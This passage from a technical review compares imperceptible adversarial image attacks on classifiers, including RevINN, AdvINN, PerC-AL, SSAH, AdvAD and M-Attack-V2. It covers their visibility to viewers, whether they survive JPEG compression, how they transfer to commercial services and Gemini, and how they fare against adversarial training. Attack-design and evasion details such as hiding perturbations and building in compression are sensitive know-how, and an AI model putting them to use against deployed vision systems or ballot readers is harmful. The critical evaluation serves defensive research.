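*RevINN* (2026) removes the embedding stage. Its network takes only the photograph and uses wavelets to split it into one coarse frequency band and three fine ones. One module alters the coarse and fine bands by exchanging information between them. Another modifies the fine bands further, with a separate branch for each. An inverse wavelet transform then assembles the altered bands into the published image.

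RevINN's published image contains all the bands that the inverse needs, whereas in AdvINN and HiNet half of the inverse's input is in a second output that the recipient never sees. An authorised user splits the RevINN image by wavelets, runs the two modules backwards and reassembles the original, without having to extract any hidden data. Anyone else with the trained network could do the same, so the owner has to keep its weights secret.

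The training combines an adversarial loss, a perceptual loss and an invertibility loss. For a targeted attack, the adversarial part is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\ell\big(C(x_{\text{recovered}}),\,y\big)+\ell\big(C(x_{\text{published}}),\,y_t\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $C$ the classifier, $y$ the correct class and $y_t$ the target. The published image should fool the classifier and the recovered one should not.

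*RevINN* reports tests on four transformer classifiers against RAE-YUV, a two-stage method that starts from an iterated gradient-sign attack:

| Classifier | Success: RAE-YUV | Success: RevINN | PSNR: RAE-YUV | PSNR: RevINN | LPIPS: RAE-YUV | LPIPS: RevINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.4% | 86.7% | 41.0 | 51.4 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| Swin-T | 86.5% | 99.0% | 42.1 | 50.6 | 0.057 | 0.007 |
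| CaiT-S | 84.2% | 82.9% | 41.5 | 51.4 | 0.071 | 0.007 |
| Visformer-S | 84.8% | 96.3% | 41.8 | 50.1 | 0.083 | 0.013 |

PSNR is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. A score of 41 corresponds to a typical change of a little over 2 levels, and a score of 51 to about 0.7. RevINN therefore changed the pictures much less. Its success rate was clearly higher on two of the classifiers, about the same on ViT-B and slightly lower on CaiT-S.

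The RevINN paper suggests that the image quality comes from exchanging information between frequencies in an invertible network, much as Chen and colleagues argue for AdvINN. Its comparison with RAE-YUV has the same weakness as theirs. RevINN optimises a perceptual loss and the gradient-sign attack behind RAE-YUV does not, so the loss may explain the difference in quality. RevINN does need invertibility, however, because the owner could not otherwise recover the original photograph.

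In practice, though, the recovery is not exact. *RevINN* describes the recovered frequency bands as closely matching the originals. Rounding is one likely reason for the difference. *PRIS* (2023), a paper on image hiding, points out that these networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, while image files usually store 8 bits per value. In the small example above, a published value of 12.4 would become 12. The inner networks would then receive a slightly different input and produce a different factor and shift, which would spread the error to the other half of the pair. Rounding typically changes a value by about 0.3 levels, which is not negligible compared with a perturbation of 0.7.

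*FIIH* (2024) makes the same criticism of existing image-hiding networks, which cannot return the secret picture without loss, and proposes a design meant to be invertible on the stored data as well. An error of a fraction of a level hardly matters for a holiday photograph, and the published image already looks almost the same as the original. The older two-stage method lowers quality, but it is better for an owner who needs every bit back, for example to verify a file's digital signature.

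## Whether people can see the result

PerC-AL, SSAH and AdvINN have each come first on at least one automatic measure of image quality. Luo, Lin and colleagues, who invented SSAH, compared it with PerC-AL on ImageNet. Chen, Wang and colleagues, who invented AdvINN, later compared all three. Lower is better on every measure in the table. AdvINN's scores are for its best version, which uses a learned target image.

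| Measure | Tested by | PerC-AL | SSAH | AdvINN | Overlap with an attack's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | SSAH team | 91 | 124 | not tested | PerC-AL minimises C2 itself |
| Coarse-band change | SSAH team | 1.59 | 0.06 | not tested | SSAH minimises an L1 version |
| LPIPS | AdvINN team | 0.0339 | 0.0352 | 0.0118 | AdvINN penalises changes in VGG-16 features |
| L2 as reported | SSAH team | 4.35 | 1.81 | not tested | AdvINN penalises something very close |
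| L2 as reported | AdvINN team | 1.93 | 6.97 | 2.66 | AdvINN penalises something very close |
| FID | SSAH team | 11.56 | 3.90 | not tested | None |
| FID | AdvINN team | 5.118 | 5.221 | 1.594 | None |

PerC-AL and SSAH had an advantage in the first two rows because each was scored on a quantity it minimises. AdvINN has only a partial advantage on LPIPS, because LPIPS weights network activations to match human judgements of similarity and AdvINN's loss does not.

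FID may not reflect what people can see, although it looks more neutral because none of the three attacks optimises it. It is calculated from the features of an Inception-v3 classifier, and adversarial perturbations are designed to disturb classifiers' features. A perturbation that transfers to Inception-v3 can therefore raise FID even if nobody can see it, while one that affects only the attacked network may hardly change FID. Luo, Lin and colleagues consider FID generally consistent with human judgement, but two attacks in their own ImageNet results make this doubtful. PGD had about twice the reported L2 of the iterated gradient-sign attack (55 against 27) and a larger coarse-band change, but a lower FID (46 against 52).

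### The same attack in two papers

SSAH has a much lower (better) FID than PerC-AL in one comparison, 3.90 against 11.56, but a slightly higher one in the other, 5.221 against 5.118. The reversal is larger for L2, where SSAH's reported value is less than half of PerC-AL's in the first comparison and more than three times as large in the second.

A difference in the photographs cannot easily explain why the two attacks' FID scores moved in opposite directions between the papers. Chen, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 photographs that the classifier had got right. Luo, Lin and colleagues probably attacked all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, judging by SSAH's running time of 38,018 seconds for 200 iterations. With only 1,000 photographs, that would be about five image passes per second, which is implausibly slow for the processor they used. FID depends on the number of images, but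 a change of sample should move both attacks' scores in the same direction.

The choice of target makes PerC-AL's scores harder to explain. Luo, Lin and colleagues ran untargeted attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues aimed every attack except SSAH at the classifier's least likely class, which is a much harder task. PerC-AL should therefore have needed a larger perturbation in their tests, yet its FID and L2 were both less than half what Luo, Lin and colleagues reported.

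The most likely explanation is that PerC-AL ran with worse settings in the SSAH comparison. Luo, Lin and colleagues report a C2 of 91 for it, more than three times its average just past the decision boundary in Zhao and colleagues' untargeted tests. That figure is in the range of the high-confidence attacks in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but Luo, Lin and colleagues mention no confidence margin for PerC-AL. They also list a learning rate for Adam, a general-purpose optimiser, whereas the original algorithm takes steps of a set length. The classifiers differed too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

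SSAH seems to have had the opposite problem. Its largest pixel change was 0.01 in its inventors' test and 0.03 in the AdvINN comparison, where it used the whole budget of 8 levels. Its success rate was also higher in the comparison, at 99.8% rather than 98.0%. The two attacks have different stopping rules, which could allow such differences. PerC-AL keeps the best successful image from its whole run. SSAH has no such selection step, and the point at which its feature loss stops changing the image depends partly on which other photographs are in the batch.

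The gap is even wider for AdvDrop, which removes detail by quantisation. On CIFAR-10, its reported largest change and L2 were 0.07 and 0.90 in the SSAH comparison, but 0.46 and 70 in the AdvINN comparison. Differences between attack scores taken from different papers therefore mostly reflect experimental settings. Comparisons within one paper are safer, but in both of these the researchers were testing their own new attack, and it had the lowest FID.

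### Two attacks that borrow from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Two newer attacks use this process in different ways.

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiffAttack, which is built on Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator. DiffAttack first runs the generator's noise removal backwards for a few steps, which turns the photograph into a partly noisy internal representation called a *latent*. It then adjusts the latent by gradient descent until the picture the generator rebuilds from it fools a classifier. One additional loss spreads the generator's attention evenly over the picture instead of leaving it on the labelled object, which is meant to improve transfer to other classifiers. Another keeps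 the similarities between parts of the picture close to those in the original, to preserve the layout. DiffAttack sets no limit on pixel changes. Going back more steps gives the attack more freedom but distorts the picture more.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, use the arithmetic of diffusion without the neural network. They mix the photograph $x$ with fixed random noise $\epsilon_0$:

$$\bar x_T=\sqrt{\alpha_T}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_T}\,\epsilon_0 .$$

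Removing exactly the same noise, step by step, would give back the original. AdvAD instead alters the noise slightly at each step:

1. Estimate the final image from the current noisy one.
2. Run the classifier on this estimate and compute the gradient of $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class.
3. Use the gradient to alter the noise, and clip the result so that it stays close to $\epsilon_0$.
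4. Remove one step's worth of the altered noise, and repeat.

The clipping guarantees that no pixel value in the final image exceeds a chosen limit on its change. Li, He and colleagues show that, before rounding, the result is

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lambda_t\,\delta_t ,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change made to the noise at step $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is a fixed weight. The random noise has cancelled out. In effect, AdvAD adds up many small gradient steps, as older attacks do.

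AdvAD's loss, $\log(1-p)$, is an important difference. Its gradient is proportional to $p$, the classifier's probability for the correct class. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, points in the same direction but is proportional to $1-p$. When the classifier is 90% sure of the correct class, the two gradients have relative sizes of 0.9 and 0.1. When its confidence has fallen to 1%, they are 0.01 and 0.99. AdvAD's steps therefore shrink as the attack succeeds, while steps based on cross-entropy would grow.

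Li, He and colleagues report averages over four classifiers, on a set of photographs compatible with ImageNet. They give AdvAD's scores and its improvement over earlier imperceptible attacks, from which the earlier attacks' scores follow by subtraction:

| | Success | L2 | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAD | 99.9% | 1.34 | 49.74 dB | 0.9971 |
| Earlier attacks | 82.6% | 2.31 | 44.98 dB | 0.9928 |

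The PSNR scores correspond to typical changes of 0.8 and 1.4 levels in pixel value. The earlier attacks may again have run with poor settings. PerC-AL and SSAH both succeeded on at least 98% of photographs in their original papers, well above the 82.6% in the table. Their L2 norms elsewhere were also close to AdvAD's. The L2 values in the previous table appear to be squared. If so, SSAH's norm is 1.35 rather than 1.81, and PerC-AL's is 1.39 rather than 1.93. DDN, which minimises L2 directly, averaged only 0.38 on ImageNet, though against a different classifier.

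### What viewers noticed

The claims that PerC-AL, SSAH and AdvINN make imperceptible changes rest on scores and example images, with no tests on viewers. Some of Luo, Lin and colleagues' illustrations show the perturbation multiplied by 25, which makes the changes easy to locate but doesn't show whether anyone would notice them at their real strength.

Other attacks have faced viewers. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* includes a test of M-Attack-V2, a transfer attack on models that take both images and text. Participants saw 50 images in random order, 25 altered and 25 untouched, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups of users:

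| Pixel budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 42% | 2% | 70% |
| 8 levels | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60% |

The paper concludes that 58% of the altered images at 16 levels pass a human check, even when people are looking for perturbations. But the participants were very reluctant to flag images, calling 78% of them clean although half were altered. A reluctant person may suspect an image and still call it clean, so the share of missed images depends on this reluctance as well as eyesight.

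Signal-detection theory offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that each image arouses some level of suspicion and that a person flags the image when the suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for clean and altered images, the distance between the two averages is

$$d' = z(\text{altered images flagged}) - z(\text{clean images flagged}),$$

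where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A $d'$ of zero means that people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. At 16 levels, $d' = -0.20-(-2.05) = 1.85$. At 8 levels, it is $-0.60-(-1.48)=0.88$.

The same model predicts that people shown one clean and one altered image, and asked to pick the altered one, would be right about 90% of the time at 16 levels and 73% at 8, compared with 50% by guessing. These estimates are rough because they treat ten groups as one average viewer, but they suggest that people could detect many of the images that "passed".

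Reducing the budget made the perturbation harder to see but weakened the attack. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 model from Google, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 94% of images with a budget of 16 levels, 69% with 8 and 20% with 4. The viewers did not judge any images at 4 levels.

The detection rates do not apply to AdvINN or PerC-AL, even though AdvINN also has a budget of 8 levels. M-Attack-V2 uses most of its budget at most pixels, and with a budget of 8 levels, its typical change is about 6 levels. AdvINN's typical change on ImageNet is only about one level, if its reported L2 is a squared norm. Viewers would probably notice AdvINN's changes less often, but nobody has measured how much less.

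### Six experts and a ballot paper

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, studied models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. An attacker who controls the printer could add noise to an empty bubble so that the model counts it as a vote. The noise must be faint enough that voters don't suspect tampering.

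To set limits, Kamal and colleagues gave six election-security experts printed examples of six attacks on four models, each at six strengths. Each expert chose the strengths they considered undetectable. The table shows the range of their answers for two of the attacks. L1 is the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

| Model attacked | L-infinity limit, in levels | L1 limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT, a transformer | 4 to 8 | 2 to 4 |
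| ResNet-20 | 16 to 32 | 8 to 20 |
| VGG-16 | 8 to 32 | 4 to 20 |
| Linear classifier | 8 to 16 | 8 to 20 |
| *Strength used for all four* | *16* | *20* |

All six experts accepted a maximum change of 16 levels when the attack targeted ResNet-20, but none accepted it when the attack targeted CaiT. The attacked model affects the pattern of the noise, and some patterns are easier to see on white paper, which has no texture to hide them.

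Kamal and colleagues then used the experts' most common answer for each attack as the limit for all four models. For CaiT, this limit was at least twice what any expert had allowed for L-infinity, and at least five times what any had allowed for L1. They defend the choice by saying that the average answers were higher than the most common ones, but for L1 the average was 12.25 and the most common answer was 20. Only 11 of the 24 answers allowed a strength of 20.

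After printing, the L1 attack was the most effective on three of the four models. It reduced CaiT's accuracy to 50.1%, about chance level, but at a strength that all six experts had ruled out. The study is therefore good evidence that visibility varies with the model, though only weak evidence that an unnoticed attack can defeat CaiT after printing.

### Calibrating a score against a familiar edit

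An LPIPS of 0.01 means little to most readers, so a comparison with an ordinary edit helps. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) gives one for an attack that changes how confident a model appears without changing its answer. At a budget of 8 levels, the perturbation is comparable on LPIPS to cropping two pixels and resizing the picture to its original size.

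Most people would never notice that crop, but they might still notice the perturbation. Cropping and resizing moves everything in the picture together and leaves a smooth sky smooth, so a viewer who hasn't seen the original has no reason to think anything has moved. Noise with the same LPIPS can put visible grain in the sky while leaving every object in place. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe their perturbation as "small but not invisible" and say that close inspection reveals it on a minority of images.

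A better calibration would use edits that look like the perturbation, such as faint random noise or light compression, and would check with viewers that edits with equal scores are equally visible. LPIPS is a reasonable starting point because it matched human judgements better than CIEDE2000 did in Sielmann's comparison. But he compared the measures over whole collections of images, and a measure can rank images well on average without giving a reliable threshold for invisibility.

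### What a sound test would involve

The first decision is whether to show viewers the original, which depends on whom the attacker needs to deceive. Someone who took the photograph can compare the two versions, but a content moderator or a voter sees only the altered one.

When the original is available, a forced-choice test works well. The viewer sees two copies of the original and one altered image, in random order, and has to pick the odd one out. Viewers can't avoid errors by calling every image clean, and they don't need to know in advance what a perturbation looks like. Guessing gives an average score of one third. Alternating the original and the altered image in the same place is a stricter test, because any difference appears as a flicker.

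When viewers would not have the original, the test should show single images and include unaltered ones, as the M-Attack-V2 study did. The unaltered images need the same resizing and file format as the others, or viewers may detect the processing instead of the attack. An image can pass this test but fail a side-by-side comparison with the original. For example, DiffAttack could replace the texture of a bird's feathers with another that looks just as natural. A viewer would find the picture natural on its own but might immediately notice the difference beside the original.

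Viewing conditions can also change the result. Fine detail is easier to see from close up, so the changes made by an attack such as SSAH could go unnoticed at 60 cm from the screen but be visible at 30 cm. The experimenter should therefore fix the viewing distance, show images at their original size, and test enlarged images separately.

A claim that people cannot see a perturbation needs many trials. Suppose viewers try to pick the altered image from a pair 100 times and are right 52 times. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 62%, so their true accuracy could be 60%, above the 50% expected from guessing. With 1,000 trials, the margin shrinks to about 3 percentage points. The trials must cover many people and many photographs, because answers from the same person or about the same image are not independent.

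Averages can hide failures. If viewers always spot the perturbation in one photograph out of ten and guess on the rest, they will be right 55% of the time, which looks close to chance. But an attacker who must always go unnoticed would still be caught on a tenth of the photographs. Results for individual images would show this, and also whether colour-based attacks fail on pale walls and grey skies.

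The attacks should be compared on the same photographs, against the same classifier and at the same confidence in the wrong label. The analysis should also count the photographs on which an attack fails. Otherwise an attack can look subtle because it failed on the difficult images and those failures were left out, as may have happened with chroma-shift in its inventors' tests.

Göpfert and colleagues came closer to this standard than most because they included pairs of identical images, which let them measure how often people mistakenly reported a difference. No published comparison tests PerC-AL, SSAH and AdvINN in this way.

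### Changes that influence people without standing out

A perturbation can affect people's judgements even when they would dismiss it as a slight flaw. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of a photograph. In one example, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, but one copy was perturbed to push neural networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat.

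Participants chose the copy that matched the question more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels, a quarter of the limit in many of the attacks above. If the perturbations had no effect on people, each copy would have received about half of the choices.

The effect was a small bias in a forced choice, and people did not mistake the object in the photograph for a cat. It also came from perturbations designed to work across several networks, which may contain more cat-like structure than those PerC-AL or SSAH tailors to a single classifier. Still, people can be affected by a perturbation without noticing it, so a test in which viewers only have to find the altered image cannot establish that the alteration had no effect on them.

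## Whether the hidden perturbation survives compression, defences and a change of model

A photograph rarely reaches a classifier exactly as the attacker left it. A website may compress it, the classifier's owner may clean it or harden the network, and the network may differ from the one on which the attacker made the perturbation. Compression is a particular problem for hidden perturbations because JPEG discards detail that people hardly see, which is where these attacks put their changes.

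### One coefficient through JPEG

JPEG rounds the cosine coefficients of each 8-by-8 block to multiples of the entries in a quantisation table. According to *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021), the table is designed to preserve coarse content and discard fine detail, because people are less sensitive to the loss of fine detail. The rounding steps are therefore usually larger for fine patterns.

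Take two perturbations of one brightness block, both with an L2 norm of 8. One is a checkerboard of +1 and −1, which mainly changes the coefficient of the finest pattern, $X_{77}$, by 6.6. The other adds 1 level to every pixel and changes $X_{00}$ by 8. With illustrative rounding steps of 40 and 10, JPEG treats them as follows:

| | Checkerboard, $X_{77}$ | +1 everywhere, $X_{00}$ |
|---|---|---|
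| Original coefficient | 3 | 963 |
| With the perturbation | 9.6 | 971 |
| Rounding step | 40 | 10 |
| Original after rounding | 0 | 960 |
| Altered after rounding | 0 | 970 |
| Remaining change | 0 | 10 |

The change to the fine coefficient disappears, while the change to the smooth one grows slightly.

A fine change can survive if the photograph's coefficient is near a rounding threshold. If $X_{77}$ had been 17 instead of 3, the checkerboard would have raised it to 23.6, past the threshold of 20, and JPEG would have stored 40 instead of 0. A change of this size would cross a threshold about one time in six if coefficients were spread evenly between multiples of 40. But in a clear sky nearly all the fine coefficients are close to zero, far from the threshold. Grass has larger ones, so hiding a perturbation in texture may also help it survive.

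JPEG's treatment of colour can weaken attacks that favour blue, as PerC-AL does on a green patch. If the attacker raises and lowers blue by 4 levels in a checkerboard, one of JPEG's colour values changes by 2 levels and brightness changes by only about half a level. JPEG often stores one colour value for every four pixels, and averaging the four cancels the colour change. This leaves a brightness checkerboard half as strong as the one in the table.

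SSAH is even more vulnerable to JPEG compression because its low-frequency constraint keeps the average of each 2-by-2 block almost unchanged in red, green and blue. JPEG averages colour over the same blocks, which removes nearly all of the colour perturbation before any rounding.

Early experiments confirmed that small perturbations are fragile. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), attack success fell most steeply after uncompressed images were saved at JPEG quality 100, which discards very little. Stronger compression reduced it further at first, but beyond a certain point attack success rose again, perhaps because compression artefacts caused misclassifications. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, was easy to undo. Its images lie barely past the decision boundary, so losing a small part of the perturbation can move them back.

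A defender can also replace the quantisation table designed for human eyes. *Feature Distillation* adds a second round of quantisation after normal decompression, only to filter out perturbations. *Countering Adversarial Examples* derives its rounding steps from the distribution of coefficients. *Shield* (2018) randomises the quantisation and combines it with an ensemble of retrained networks.

But *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that standard JPEG was already failing against stronger attacks. Coarse changes remain after compression, and rounding hard enough to remove them damages the picture so much that the classifier may still mislabel it. An attacker who expects compression can also include it in the optimisation, using a smooth approximation of rounding like the one in AdvDrop. The resulting changes will tend to be larger or coarser, which makes them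 easier to see.

### How PerC-AL and AdvINN fared after processing

Zhao and colleagues tested high-confidence examples, with margins $\kappa$ of 20 and 40, against JPEG and *bit-depth reduction*, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels. With 16 levels instead of 256, the permitted values are 17 apart, so rounding usually removes a change of 1 but always preserves a change of 17.

The larger margin made all the attacks more robust. The iterated gradient-sign attack was the most robust but produced the worst image quality. Among the other four, PerC-C&W beat Carlini-Wagner in every case, and PerC-AL consistently beat DDN.

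This is probably the main practical benefit of using colour distance. It lets the attacker make larger changes in RGB, which are more likely to survive rounding. The mistakes that Rony and colleagues found in PerC-AL's colour-difference code don't invalidate these success rates, but they cast doubt on how well the larger changes were hidden. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a defender could reduce bit depth directly in a perceptual colour space, but they did not test this. It would round away small perceived differences even when the RGB changes are large.

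Chen, Wang and colleagues ran the same two kinds of test on AdvINN and added two versions of NRP, a *purifier* network that tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. For each defence, they plotted the attack's success rate against its FID.

Varying the weight of AdvINN's adversarial loss from its usual value of 3 up to 400 produced a curve from faint perturbations that are easy to remove to stronger ones that survive but worsen FID. Without a defence, AdvINN succeeded on every image at every weight tested. The other attacks ran only at their recommended settings, so each contributed a single point.

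Among the attacks with an FID between 2 and 16, AdvINN was the most robust to JPEG compression. It was also more robust than most of them to bit-depth reduction and NRP, but less robust than SSAH. PGD and a gradient-sign attack aimed at the least likely class were more robust than AdvINN, but their FIDs were 35 and 25.

SSAH's results fit how JPEG and bit-depth reduction work. JPEG mainly removes fine detail, where SSAH puts its changes, while bit-depth reduction affects fine and coarse patterns alike. Luo, Lin and colleagues also found SSAH robust to bit-depth reduction on CIFAR-10, but they did not report a JPEG test, which would have been much harder for SSAH.

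The comparison has two problems. First, SSAH was the only untargeted attack, so it still succeeded if a defence left an image with any wrong label, while the other attacks needed their target label. This may explain part of SSAH's lead. Second, only AdvINN's strength was adjusted to trade image quality for survival. PerC-AL might have done better against JPEG with a confidence margin of 40.

AdvINN also achieves its best quality scores and its best survival rates at different settings. With the usual weight, its FID is 1.594, just below the range in which Chen, Wang and colleagues claim the lead. An attacker who raises the weight until the FID reaches 5 loses AdvINN's FID advantage over PerC-AL and SSAH.

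A defender may prefer to flag a suspicious image instead of repairing it. A simple detector would classify the image before and after light compression and flag it if the label changes. This should catch many perturbations that stop just past the decision boundary, but it would also flag some clean images. An attacker can respond by increasing the confidence margin, which again requires a more visible perturbation.

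### Transfer to other classifiers

Zhao and colleagues made untargeted examples on Inception v3 and tried them on three other networks. They counted only the 767 photographs that all four networks had originally classified correctly. The table shows the percentage that fooled each network:

| Attack | GoogLeNet, $\kappa=20$ | VGG-16, $\kappa=20$ | ResNet-152, $\kappa=20$ | GoogLeNet, $\kappa=40$ | VGG-16, $\kappa=40$ | ResNet-152, $\kappa=40$ |
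|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient sign | 4.2 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 4.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| DDN | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| PerC-C&W | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| PerC-AL | 2.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 2.4 |

Even at $\kappa=40$, where Inception v3 misclassified the photographs with high confidence, the PerC attacks fooled another network at most 7.2% of the time, or on about 55 photographs. PerC-AL beat DDN by 11 or 12 photographs on VGG-16 and tied with it on ResNet-152. Colour distance may help transfer a little, but an attacker without access to the real target would still fail on more than nine photographs in ten.

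In a harder test of SSAH, Luo, Lin and colleagues made perturbations on small networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and used them against ImageNet classifiers, which have different classes and much larger images. This is possible because SSAH attacks features instead of class scores. With a bound of 10 levels, it succeeded on 16.9% to 19.1% of images across all eight combinations of networks and datasets. GD-UAP, a method that makes one perturbation for all images, succeeded on 10.2% to 14.6%.

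Random noise, however, succeeded 9.2% of the time against one ImageNet classifier and 10.2% of the time against the other. An attacker could therefore get about half of SSAH's success rate without computing a gradient.

### Three online services in 2022

Luo, Lin and colleagues also tested transfer to commercial image-recognition services whose models and training data they did not know. They sampled 200 ImageNet photographs, made the perturbations on a ResNet-152, and submitted the results without using the services' answers to improve them. These are the success rates:

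| Attack | Microsoft Azure | Tencent Cloud | Baidu AI Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 16.26% | 15.83% | 17.82% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 13.82% | 21.71% | 27.72% |
| PerC-AL | 15.45% | 18.61% | 18.81% |
| SSAH | 18.70% | 37.98% | 36.63% |

The percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 200. The Azure figures all fit a total of 123 and the Baidu figures fit 101, so the researchers probably left out photographs that the service misclassified even before they were altered. In that case, SSAH beat AdvDrop on Azure by 23 photographs to 20, which could easily be chance. Its lead on Baidu is more convincing, with 37 photographs against 18 for AdvDrop and 19 for PerC-AL.

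These perturbations were also larger than those that gave SSAH its best image-quality scores. The limit for the online tests was 8 levels, whereas SSAH's largest change in the main ImageNet test averaged 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or between 2 and 3 levels. The results therefore don't show that SSAH's least visible perturbations transfer to commercial services.

They are also very weak evidence about the same companies' services in 2026, because a provider can replace its model, or change how it resizes and compresses uploads, without announcing it. The test shows that a transfer attack on unknown commercial systems was feasible in 2022, and M-Attack-V2's success against Gemini 3.8 Flash shows that it still is. It is not known whether SSAH, PerC-AL or AdvINN would transfer to such a model.

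### Networks hardened by adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the image. Luo, Lin and colleagues tested two versions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with white-box attacks and a bound of 8 levels. One version, FSAT, makes its training examples by scattering the features of a batch of images. The other, TRADES, trains the network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for a clean image and its perturbed copy. The table shows how accurate the networks remained, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

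| Attack | FSAT, CIFAR-10 | FSAT, CIFAR-100 | TRADES, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.98% | 74.11% | 84.92% | 56.94% |
| AdvDrop | 70.26% | 40.83% | 84.42% | 56.37% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 60.60% | 25.04% | 81.24% | 48.51% |
| PerC-AL | 89.80% | 74.00% | 84.70% | 56.90% |
| SSAH | 60.43% | 4.85% | 78.68% | 49.23% |

SSAH almost completely defeated FSAT on CIFAR-100. Against TRADES, it lowered accuracy by only 6 to 8 points, and Carlini-Wagner did slightly better on CIFAR-100.

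One possible reason is that hardened networks are less sensitive to fine detail, as Yin and colleagues found. Binxiao Huang and colleagues likewise found in *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) that adversarially trained models rely heavily on low-frequency content, which SSAH's constraint protects from change.

The TRADES column nevertheless makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* includes a TRADES network with nearly the same accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 84.9%. AutoAttack, which combines four strong attacks, reduced that accuracy to 52.5% with the same bound of 8 levels. The two networks have different designs, but the 26-point gap between AutoAttack and SSAH suggests that SSAH failed on many images that an attacker could have altered successfully. AutoAttack is not designed to hide its changes within the bound.

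PerC-AL's results are even less informative about the defences. It barely changed either network's accuracy here, but Rony and colleagues found that it fooled hardened ImageNet networks at least 99.8% of the time when the size of its changes was unlimited. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, its largest changes often exceeded 8 levels even against an ordinary network, so the bound is a likely reason it failed here. Adversarial training probably makes PerC-AL's changes more visible rather than stopping the attack altogether.

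### Training against a perceptual distance

FSAT and TRADES train against perturbations within a pixel norm, but an attacker doesn't have to respect that norm. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi instead train against every perturbation within a given LPIPS distance. They call this perceptual adversarial training (PAT), and its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x',x)\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

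Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $d$ is LPIPS without its learned weights. The inner maximisation finds the worst image an attacker could make within distance $\epsilon$, and training adjusts the network to classify that image correctly. If $d$ were an Lp norm, this would be ordinary adversarial training.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate it with an attack. Their strongest, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), maximises

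$$\max_{i\neq y}\big(z_i(x')-z_y(x')\big)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(x',x)-\epsilon\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Inside the permitted distance the penalty is zero, so the attack can concentrate on fooling the classifier. Outside it, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess distance. The full attack searches for a suitable $\lambda$. PAT uses a faster version that skips this search and sometimes goes beyond the permitted distance, which is acceptable in training but not in a test.

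The distance can come from a separate network, AlexNet, or from the classifier being trained. In the second case, the definition of "similar" changes as the classifier learns.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with human judgements before relying on it. They showed people an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven attacks at three strengths. People called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. Across the attacks, average LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated with the share of pairs that people called different ($r=0.94$). This supports using LPIPS to compare types of attack, but not as a visibility threshold for individual photographs.

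They then tested ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks included changing JPEG coefficients, moving pixels and recolouring the image. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under each attack. "All five" is the share of photographs classified correctly under every attack in the columns between it and "Clean".

| Training | Clean | Displacement | Recolouring | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | All five | LPA |
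|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity | 81.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 | 75.3% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, own features | 72.6% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

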